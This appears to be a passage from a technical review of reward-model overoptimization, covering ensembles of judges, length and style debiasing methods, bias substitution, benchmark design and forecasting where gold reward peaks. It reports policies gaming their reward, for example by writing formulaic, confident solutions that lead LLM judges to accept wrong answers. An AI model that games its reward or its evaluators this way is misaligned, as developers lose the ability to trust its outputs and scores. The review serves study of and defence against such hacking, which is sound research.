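Ensemble members with different base models should make more varied errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested such a group, though its members were language models acting as judges, not reward models trained on comparisons. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solved school mathematics problems. A judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The judges never saw the true answers, which Rentschler and Roberts used to measure accuracy.

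When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in longer training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again learned templates that led most of the judges to accept wrong answers.

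The average was already fairly conservative because it uses logarithms, so a low probability from one judge reduces it sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The policy could still raise the average, which suggests that the judges were all susceptible to confident assertions. All four had been trained on large amounts of human writing, in which confident wording and correct answers may often occur together.

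Outside evidence worked much better than additional judges. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single judge the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. These few answers provided information that, by Afrin and Shihab's proof, judges' scores alone cannot provide. Math answers are easy to check, though, and developers may have no equivalent for the quality of an essay. The result also comes from one task with fairly small models, so it doesn't establish how trained reward models from different families would behave.

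### What would the members have to disagree about?

Averaging reward models cancels a bias towards length only if some members reward length and others penalize it. For example, length weights of 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero. Taking the lower of the two scores instead gives −0.5|l|, where l is length relative to the typical response, which penalizes responses that are unusually long or short. Differences between members help only if they change the sign or size of a harmful weight, and many ways of making members differ leave both largely unchanged.

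| Difference between members | Errors that averaging can reduce | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Effects of starting weights and data order | Errors from pretraining and from the shared data |
| Pretraining run or base model | Errors of one pretrained representation | Simple features, correlations in the preference data |
| Sample of pairs from one source | Chance correlations | The real correlation between length and quality |
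| Group of annotators | Tastes that differ between groups | Tastes that the groups share |
| Relation between length and preference | Reliance on length | Reliance on other features |

Using different base models in an ensemble may do little to cancel shared biases. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested use three kinds of base model, but all five penalize hedging and favor one Qwen model's style, so an ensemble of them would keep both biases. Combining DeBERTa with a newer model could offset part of the length bias, because they err in opposite directions. That difference probably comes from the training data rather than the base model, since the four newer models penalized padding whether they used Qwen or Llama.

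Differences between annotators are another source of diversity. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who voted for it. Each new model reduces the remaining mismatch, so the procedure favours adding members with different preferences, and the eight did rank responses differently. Such an ensemble can represent both people who like lists and people who dislike them, but if nearly everyone who labelled the data prefers lists, nearly all the members will too.

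The most direct way to keep an ensemble's members from sharing a length bias is to train them on datasets where length relates differently to preference. For example, longer answers might win most pairs in one dataset and shorter answers in another. The members would then all learn the features that predict preference in every dataset, but score length differently. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on different datasets or groups of annotators, but they did not test this. Developers can only vary the shortcuts they know about, so the members could still share other biases.

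## Does removing one shortcut move the limit?

Averaging can't remove a bias towards length that every member of an ensemble has, so developers also try to remove it from a single reward model. These attempts also test the shortcut account. If reliance on length causes the fall in gold reward, removing that reliance should let developers optimize a policy further before its quality peaks. Debiased reward models have often produced better policies, but in one experiment a penalty on length made a policy overconfident and less accurate.

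In the Gaussian example, successfully removing one of two shortcuts raises the limit but does not eliminate it. Let the proxy reward be q + 0.5·l + 0.5·h, where h is how confident an answer sounds, and let the gold reward be q − 0.5·l² − 0.5·h², so unusual length or confidence lowers it. If the three features are independent, the gold reward peaks at 1 after 3 nats. Removing the length term from the proxy moves the peak to 10 nats and doubles its height. At 3 nats, the average answer sounds only slightly more confident than before the removal (1.1 standard deviations above the reference policy instead of 1.0). At the new peak, it is 2 standard deviations above, and confidence alone now sets the limit.

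### Changing how the reward model learns

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two output heads on a shared network. One head learns the part of the score that correlates with length, and the other learns the rest. Developers discard the length head before they optimize a policy.

Ye and colleagues target several shortcuts at once with a method called PRISM. They compute a set of features for each response, such as its length and the variety of its vocabulary, and ask GPT-4o to rate others, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. The reward model then minimizes

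−log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σ ρ_j².

Here m is the preferred response's lead in score, and K measures how alike the two responses are in these features, from 0 to 1. The first term requires a slightly larger lead when the features are alike, which gives more influence to pairs that the shortcuts cannot explain. In the second term, ρ_j is the correlation between the score and feature j within a batch of training examples. Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, so a pair with equal scores has a residual of at most 0.525 instead of 0.5. Most of the method's effect may therefore come from the penalty on correlations. Their features also include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, which is an odd choice because a better answer should usually be more helpful. Penalizing this correlation could remove some of what the reward model ought to learn.

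Liu and colleagues' reweighting method, DynaCF, uses fixed rules to rewrite the preferred response in each pair, for example by deleting headings and repeated sentences or replacing flattering phrases with neutral ones. For mathematics and code, a rewrite must keep every number. A pair's sensitivity is the average change in the preferred response's score lead over the rejected one, plus an extra amount if the rewritten response would lose. The pair's training weight is 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1.

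Such weights can remove a bonus. Structured responses won 65.5% of the relevant pairs in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample, which made the best-fitting bonus 0.64 points. If each of those wins counted half as much, structured responses would win 48.7% of the weighted pairs, and the best-fitting bonus would be −0.05 points. Liu and colleagues also tried adding the rewritten responses to the training data as preferred answers, but this gave lower accuracy than using them only to set the weights.

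The table applies the earlier estimate of content and style effects to the easy and hard pairs in RM-Bench. The Skywork model has the same base model as PRISM but different training data.

| Reward model | Accuracy, hard pairs | Accuracy, easy pairs | Content lead m | Style effect s | s/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 89.0% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 90.6% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.13 |
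| Bradley-Terry, Qwen3-4B | 41.3% | 91.3% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 91.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Bradley-Terry, Qwen3-8B | 49.8% | 90.3% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.01 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | 54.4% | 90.4% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

DynaCF reduced the effect of style relative to content at both model sizes, although style still mattered about as much as content in the smaller model. PRISM's scores on RM-Bench barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, while those of a Bradley-Terry model with the same base correlated strongly with length. Yet PRISM still chose the wrong response in more than half of the hard pairs. One likely reason is that RM-Bench also varies formatting, which is not among the features Ye and colleagues describe. Another is that a correlation across many prompts can be near zero even if style changes the ranking of two responses to the same prompt.

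### What happened to the policies

Liu and colleagues did not optimize a policy, so DynaCF's effect on the Goodhart limit is unknown. Better accuracy on test pairs doesn't show that a policy can be optimized further.

Ye and colleagues did test policies, using PRISM to choose the best of eight responses from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and, separately, to label response pairs for direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2, PRISM's policies beat GPT-4 more often than policies based on ODIN, a Bradley-Terry model or RRM, which adds training pairs with responses written for other prompts. PRISM's responses were of moderate length, so its advantage does not seem to come from padding. But choosing the best of eight responses moves the policy at most 1.2 nats from the reference policy. A higher win rate there means that the reward model selects better answers early in optimization,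 but it is little evidence of where quality peaks.

In the most encouraging result, from *On the Robustness of Reward Models*, Hong and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero, which discourages extreme scores. A policy optimized against the regularized reward model wrote responses that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to write responses that are both shorter and better. It is less direct evidence about removing a shortcut, because the penalty does not target length specifically.

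### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues penalized length directly and then measured what else had changed. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each response relative to others for the same prompt. The reward was

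r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. With λ = 8, every extra 100 tokens cost eight points. They ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each value of λ. The table compares the runs without a penalty and those with the strongest one.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
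| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

There was no statistically significant change in accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, or in the policy's tendency to give in to a user who disagrees. Optimizing against the reward model without a penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in the penalized runs. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where the correction suppresses one spurious feature and optimization amplifies another.

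Their explanation is that hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give hedged answers lower scores.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of removing a shortcut. Lamparth and colleagues chose the values of λ by hand instead of matching them to the reward model's reliance on length, so the penalty may have been much larger than the bias. In that case, the runs show the effect of rewarding brevity. Shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy directly by leaving the policy less room to work towards an answer.

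Correlated features make both outcomes possible. Suppose that longer answers contain more hedging in the reference policy, giving length and confidence a correlation of −0.5, and that quality is independent of both. Let the proxy reward be q + b·l + 0.25·h, with the same gold reward as before. The table shows the average shift in length and confidence at β = 1, and the peak gold reward.

| Length weight b | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Goodhart limit | Highest gold reward |
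|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the original bias | +0.38 | 0 | 30 nats | 3.6 |
| 0, exact removal | −0.13 | +0.25 | 87 nats | 6.4 |
| −0.5, a penalty twice the size of the bias | −0.63 | +0.50 | 1.8 nats | 0.8 |

In the first row, the policy sounds no more confident than before, because the length bonus encourages hedging and offsets the confidence bonus. A developer who examined that policy would not find the confidence bonus. Removing the length bonus exposes it, but the limit still nearly triples. The oversized penalty lowers the limit to 1.8 nats. Exact removal can also do harm. In this example, it lowers the highest gold reward when unusual confidence is more than twice as harmful as unusual length.

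### Relearning a different shortcut

*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect in image classifiers, where suppressing one shortcut can strengthen reliance on others. Geirhos and colleagues' hiring example follows the same pattern.

The cause there differs from that in the length-penalty experiment. A classifier that can no longer use one shortcut still has errors to reduce, so training increases the weight on other features that predict the label. Suppose a network has to estimate quality from length and formatting alone, and each pair of these three variables has a correlation of 0.5. The best linear estimate gives length and formatting a weight of 0.33 each. If the network cannot use length, the best weight on formatting rises to 0.50.

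By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues prove that subtracting a feature's linear contribution from the score after training leaves the reliance on every other feature unchanged, when measured on the data used to estimate the correction. In the example, formatting would keep its weight of 0.33. Any increase in formatting would then come from the policy, which allocates its KL budget differently and is no longer indirectly affected by the length bonus.

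Methods that change training, such as ODIN, PRISM and DynaCF, are exposed to both effects. PRISM and DynaCF reduce the risk by covering several features, but the reward model can still rely on a feature that nobody listed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier reinforcement learning case in which Miao and colleagues (2025) penalized length and still found some reward hacking.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell removal from redirection

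Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards at the same β. They check how true quality changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. A correction is a successful mitigation if quality rises and no other spurious feature changes, and a contaminated success if quality rises but another feature changes. It is bias substitution if another feature changes and quality doesn't improve, and overcorrection if quality falls and no other feature changes. If neither changes, the correction has had no visible effect. A further label covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate them, such as human labels or labels from a language model.

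Their main theorem concerns tests on a fixed set of responses, which they call the audit distribution. No score computed from those responses can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates between fixed responses, correlations with length, and any combination of these scores.

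The proof changes only the reference policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same. This is enough because, by the Gaussian formula, removing a length weight of 0.5 changes the average of any other feature by −0.5/β times that feature's covariance with length in the reference policy. The test set contains no information about that covariance. In the table, true quality is q, the proxy is q + 0.5·l before the correction and q afterwards, all variances are 1 and β is 1.

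| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.15 | +0.15 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.15 | +0.15 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | Overcorrection |

A developer with one test set would get identical scores in all four cases.

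A second theorem establishes that an evaluator can assign the right class by sampling from the policies optimized before and after the correction and measuring the change in true quality and in every other spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those two measurements define the classes. But true quality is hard to measure, and the list of spurious features is never complete. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a good result can only show that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

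They recommend running best-of-n or brief reinforcement learning from at least two unrelated reference policies, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. If quality falls, developers can try removing only part of the bias. An improvement means the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

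The classes do not reliably show whether a correction moves the Goodhart limit, because they compare policies at the same β rather than at the same KL distance. In the last row of the table, optimizing against the original reward improves quality by 1.15 at 0.78 nats, while optimizing against the corrected reward improves it by 1.00 at 0.50 nats. If the developer lowers β until the corrected policy also reaches 0.78 nats, the improvement is 1.24. The correction classed as overcorrection at a fixed β therefore gives higher quality at the same KL distance. The same holds for quality in the bias substitution row, where confidence only returns to the reference policy's level. In contaminated success, by contrast, quality is higher at the distance tested, but the feature that moved may do more harm at larger distances.

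### Published corrections under optimization

Lamparth and colleagues also applied two published length corrections to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, and used the corrected scores for best-of-n sampling. The first correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a single direction. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score.

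Across pooled responses to all AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now had negative correlations with length, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before calibration. On school mathematics problems, all five models had positive correlations, again stronger than before in the four newer models.

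The pooled correlation between reward and length partly reflects differences between prompts. Optimization only changes which answers a policy gives to each prompt, so subtracting the whole correlation penalizes length too much.

Quality changed less consistently. After adjustment for length, the win rate of the selected responses fell in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, accuracy on the math problems fell by 3.6 points. Removing a direction did better and still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

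Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works that try to reduce biases in preference learning. In five, including the two corrections that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured optimized policies and reported higher quality, but did not report how a stated list of other spurious features changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of an optimized policy. None of the 30 reported enough to certify a successful mitigation under the second theorem, and none measured confidence in an optimized policy.

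That finding concerns missing measurements, so it doesn't imply that the corrections failed. Twelve reports of higher quality are evidence for debiasing, as are the results of Hong and colleagues. A correlation between two features also doesn't always lead to substitution. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. This suggests that a length penalty could increase sycophancy, but the GRPO runs showed no significant increase on a different measure of it.

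The favourable results usually rest on win rates, while Lamparth and colleagues based their unfavourable result on factual accuracy and calibration. Both could be true of the same policy, because a judge comparing two answers may prefer the brief, confident one without checking whether it is correct.

### Comparing the peaks

A direct test would optimize the same policy against a reward model with and without the correction, and plot gold reward against KL distance for each. If length caused the decline, the two curves should start close together and separate as the distance grows, with a later and higher peak for the corrected reward model. If the peak stays where it was, length was not the main cause. If the peak moves to a larger KL distance and another feature is increasing rapidly there, that feature is a good candidate for the next shortcut to remove.

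The experiments with PRISM and the length penalty do not provide these curves. Ye and colleagues tested best-of-n only at n = 8, and Lamparth and colleagues compared penalties after a fixed number of steps. The closest evidence is from Rafailov and colleagues, who found that a length penalty did not remove overoptimization in direct alignment. This suggests that length is not the only cause of the decline, but a second shortcut may have taken over, or there may be a cause unrelated to shortcuts.

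## Can reliance on spurious features, measured in advance, predict overoptimization?

Finding where gold reward peaks takes a full optimization run for each reward model, so a forecast from the reward model alone would save a lot of compute. The shortcut account suggests that the more weight a reward model gives to length or style, the sooner gold reward should peak. The closest existing tests predict how well an optimized policy will do, not the KL distance at which gold reward peaks.

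### What a forecast needs

The natural measure of reliance is the weight b from the Gaussian example. To estimate it, a developer would lengthen answers by one standard deviation without changing their content, then divide the resulting change in score by the change from a one-standard-deviation increase in quality. The predicted Goodhart limit is then (1 + b²)/(8c²b⁴), where c is the harm from unusual length.

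The fourth power makes this forecast sensitive to small errors in b. If b is really 0.5 and c is 0.5, the limit is 10 nats, but a 10% error in measuring b would change the forecast to 7.1 or 14.7 nats. The limit also depends on facts that can't be learned by measuring b. In the table, the length weight is 0.5 in every row.

| Situation | Goodhart limit |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10 nats |
| Unusual length does half as much harm | 40 nats |
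| Unusual length does twice as much harm | 2.5 nats |
| Length and quality correlate at +0.3 in the reference policy | 2.5 nats |
| Length and quality correlate at −0.3 in the reference policy | 214 nats |
| A token limit keeps the average length within one standard deviation of usual | No peak from length |

The harm is the hardest of these to measure because it concerns answers longer than any in the training data. To estimate it, a developer could ask people to rate answers that an editor has lengthened well beyond the usual range. Comparing two reward models is easier because c cancels out of the ratio of their limits.

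The correlations are easier to estimate, but they describe the reference policy, not the reward model. This is also why Lamparth and colleagues could prove that a fixed test set cannot classify a correction. When length and quality correlate at −0.3, optimizing against a reward model with a length weight of 0.3 leaves average length unchanged, while optimizing against one that ignores length makes answers shorter. A forecast should therefore also use the covariance between score and length among the reference policy's answers. The budget Aouad and colleagues propose depends on the number of comparisons and uses neither quantity, so it would be the same for two reward models with very different length weights.

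### Sixteen ways to test a reward model

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs by how well their scores track overoptimization. They used mathematics problems, where correctness can stand in for gold reward, and 14 public reward models, some of which score each step of a solution. Two policies, one based on Mistral and one on Llama 3, each wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. Kim and colleagues ran best-of-n on these answers up to n = 1,024, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.93 nats.

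They fitted the best-of-n equation from Gao and colleagues to the gold curve f and the proxy curve g, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

γ = ∫|f − g| / ∫f,

the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve. A value of zero means that the two rewards rise together. Measuring γ for one reward model takes over 500,000 scores, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small test that could replace it.

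The table gives the r² between γ and the test score for seven of the designs. In most rows, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The row with three styles on both sides averages over all nine pairs instead.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
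| GPT-4o's version of the human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o's version | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o's version | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o's version | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

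Kim and colleagues conclude that a test of reward models should compare several answers per problem, take them from many language models, and make correct and wrong answers as similar as possible in everything but correctness. The design in the top row, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, does not meet the last condition. The correct solutions, written by humans, averaged 219 tokens, and the wrong, machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers or fail by preferring long ones. One small OpenAssistant model lost much of its accuracy when GPT-4o's versions of the human solutions replaced the originals.

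The design with three styles on both sides, taken from RM-Bench, comes closest here to predicting overoptimization from reliance on style, but it tracked γ poorly. When Kim and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both answers had the same style, r² for the Mistral policy fell from 0.41 to 0.34, so the comparisons across styles added a little information. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a more favourable result: reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-n gains in mathematics and programming. Neither result settles whether reliance on style predicts overoptimization, because an RM-Bench score mixes the ability to judge content with resistance to style. The two could be separated without new data by comparing the ratio s/m, calculated earlier from accuracy on easy and hard pairs, with γ for the same 14 reward models.

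Even a perfect forecast of γ would not show where gold reward peaks, because γ can be high when optimization is wasted as well as when it does damage. In the Gaussian example, a reward model with a length weight of 1 has a γ of 1 if extra length is harmless, although its gold reward never falls. If extra length is harmful and the weight is 0.5, γ is only 0.68 over the same 5.93 nats, yet gold reward peaks at 10.

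γ did predict the quality of policies. It correlated strongly with accuracy after best-of-64, though on the original problems this is partly automatic, because both numbers come from the answers that the same reward model selects. The reinforcement learning runs are a more independent check, and there r² exceeded 0.7. But the test designs that tracked γ best were not the best predictors of those runs. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ managed 0.74 for reinforcement learning, while another reached 0.83. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. Since they could run reinforcement learning with only nine or ten reward models per policy, the difference may also be chance.

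### Accuracy and reward variance

Most benchmarks report a reward model's accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the optimized policy, and reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently under overoptimization. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and performance after RLHF among the top reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* recommends spending a fixed labelling budget on more responses per prompt rather than more prompts, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results.

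*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) explains part of this gap. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost no gradient to follow. The paper proves that the time needed for any given gain in reward grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

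Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and six reward models, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They made the sixth by compressing the gold scores, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations are partly due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

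Reward variance seems to be a better guide to how fast a policy improves than to where it peaks. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but is otherwise equivalent to halving β, so the limit in nats stays the same. In best-of-n, doubling the scores has no effect because only their order matters. Reliance on length can also increase variance, because it moves the scores of long and short answers further apart. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise with it.

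Accuracy is more informative about the later part of a run. Razin and colleagues found that, at a given gold reward, policies trained with more accurate reward models had usually moved a shorter KL distance. They also prove that which reward model works better can depend on the initial policy, so no single ranking of reward models can predict the outcome for every policy.

### RewardBench 2 and its own shortcuts

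Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to better predict how well reward models work in downstream use. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them from real users and absent from the tests usually applied to policies. In five of the domains, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. They evaluated over 100 reward models and report that scores correlate strongly with performance under best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, the scores are helpful but not enough to choose a reward model. Performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model scored well.

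The sixth domain, Ties, comes closest to measuring reliance on irrelevant features. Its questions have several equally good answers, as when a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" has some preference unrelated to correctness that a policy can exploit. Overall averages can hide this weakness. The reward model with the highest average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on Ties, while two language-model judges with averages of 80.5 and 82.1 scored about 90.

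A reward model may also use shortcuts to pass the benchmark. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface features that separate preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench 2. They used a language model to propose patterns and write each as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that a statistical test associated with either preferred or rejected responses, then tested whether each association replicated on held-out examples.

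| Domain | Surface features that separate the responses |
|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting, mostly in rejected responses |
| Safety | Refusals, especially apologetic ones |
| Ties | Length |
| Math | An opening in the style of a teacher |
| Factuality | Markdown headers |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates |

In Focus, the correct response stays on topic and the others drift from the question. Length and formatting also distinguish the rejected responses, so a reward model that has learned to penalize padding could score well without detecting the drift. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested are biased against padding.

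In the Safety domain, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and nearly every response containing one was preferred. This result needs a different reading because refusing is the correct behaviour in these items, each of which Malik and colleagues built from one refusal and three responses that comply. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" predict the label because they express the opinion the classifier has to detect. A reward model that favoured refusals everywhere would still pass the Safety items, so they cannot reveal excessive refusal.

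Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these features, and a feature that separates the responses may not influence the scores. In their work on text classifiers, they found ten surface features in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited each feature out of the text and measured how the prediction changed. BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. The one feature that neither classifier used had an odds ratio of 10. The same editing step would directly measure a reward model's reliance on a feature. It gives only an upper bound when one edit removes several features, and it misses anything that a short program can't detect, such as tone.

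### Finding the peak while optimizing

Developers can also look for the turning point itself. For best-of-n, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of responses with both a proxy score and a trusted quality score, from a stronger judge for example. HedgeTune replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, and estimates the average quality Q(u) at each percentile. It then searches for the n at which average quality stops changing:

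∫ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u from 0 to 1.

The left side is the slope of V(n), the expected quality of the best of n. For a reward model with Q(u) = u − u⁴⁹, quality rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the highest score. Solving the equation gives n = 7, where average quality is 0.75, compared with 0.48 for a single draw and 0.32 for the best of 100.

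Khalaf and colleagues rely on a theorem that average quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose answers are correct if their proxy scores fall between the median and the 99th percentile, or in the top 0.01%, and wrong otherwise. The chance that best-of-n picks a correct answer then rises from 49% at n = 1 to 93% at n = 6, falls to 6% at n = 500, and rises again to 63% at n = 10,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n when quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it. Without that condition, HedgeTune could return a trough, so a developer should plot average quality over the full range of n.

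HedgeTune can also be applied to soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, favouring higher scores to a degree set by a parameter λ. In one test, the proxy and the true reward disagreed only in the top 5% of 60,000 responses, and tuning λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 onwards. In another test, which used small reward models trained on noisy labels, HedgeTune found the peak in true reward wherever there was one. If the proxy is misleading throughout, the best setting is λ = 0, which leaves the reference policy unchanged.

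Collecting trusted scores is the main cost. Half of the responses that best-of-1,000 selects come from the top 0.07% of proxy scores, and a random sample of 10,000 responses contains only about seven from that range. A developer should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on high-scoring responses. The calibration also covers only responses that the reference policy writes, so it cannot locate the peak for reinforcement learning.

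The reweighting formula suggests a check that could work there. It implies that average gold reward stops rising when its covariance with the proxy reward under the current policy reaches zero. At that point, among the policy's answers to a prompt, those that score higher are no longer better. A developer can estimate the covariance by having people rate a few hundred current answers. In the Gaussian example, the covariance falls in a straight line against the square root of the KL distance. With b and c both 0.5, it is 1 at the start and 0.5 at 2.5 nats. A line through those two points reaches zero at 10 nats, which is where gold reward peaks. Real policies only approximate the exact solution, and a shortcut that appears late would bend the line, so the developer would need to repeat the forecast as training continues.

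Changes inside the policy may warn of overoptimization with less effort. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper compares the policy's activations for eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones, and finds clear differences between the groups. Sixteen responses that the researchers had already sorted are weak evidence that activations can provide this warning, because a warning system would have to recognize kinds of overoptimization that nobody had yet labelled.

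### An experiment that would test the forecast

A decisive test would plant a spurious feature whose strength and harm the experimenter controls. The feature could be the number of headings, tested in the gold-and-proxy set-up from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A program would strip the headings from each response before the gold model scores it, so that the gold model's own bias toward headings doesn't affect the score. The experimenter would then subtract c times the square of the difference between the original number of headings and the usual number, choosing c to set the harm.

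The next step is to build five datasets of training pairs in which the response with more headings wins 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with the same differences in quality in each dataset. Reward models of four sizes from one pretrained family would be trained on each dataset. For each size, there would also be ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed, ensembles whose members come from different pretraining runs, and ensembles whose members were trained on datasets with opposite relations between headings and preference.

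Before any optimization, the experimenter would add headings to held-out answers, measure each reward model's weight b and publish a forecast of its peak. The harm must be large enough for the peak to occur within the range the experiment can test. With c = 1, the Gaussian formula puts the peak at 5.7 nats for b = 0.4 and 0.8 nats for b = 0.7. Khalaf and colleagues used a public dataset with 12,600 responses per prompt, enough to reach 8.4 nats. The same pool of responses could be used for every reward model, so only a subset would need separate reinforcement learning runs, each with several seeds.

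The most important comparisons hold either size or b fixed. Reward models of the same size but different b should peak at different distances, and those of different sizes but equal b should peak at about the same distance. If larger models with equal b still peak later, size protects a policy in some way other than by reducing reliance on headings. The forecast should also beat simpler ones based on accuracy, reward variance or the number of parameters.

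Some runs should use harmless headings (c = 0), because the reward models will have other shortcuts and their gold reward may peak anyway. The planted feature's effect would then show up as an earlier peak than in those runs. Repeating the runs with a reference policy in which headings accompany better or worse answers would test whether correlation matters as much as it does in the Gaussian example. People should also rate answers from a few distances on each curve, in case the gold model shares some other bias with the proxies.

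The forecast could succeed for best-of-n and fail for reinforcement learning, which can produce answers with more headings than any in the pool. The experimenter could then measure b again on those answers. If b had changed, the original measurement was correct but did not extend to the answers the policy had learned to write.
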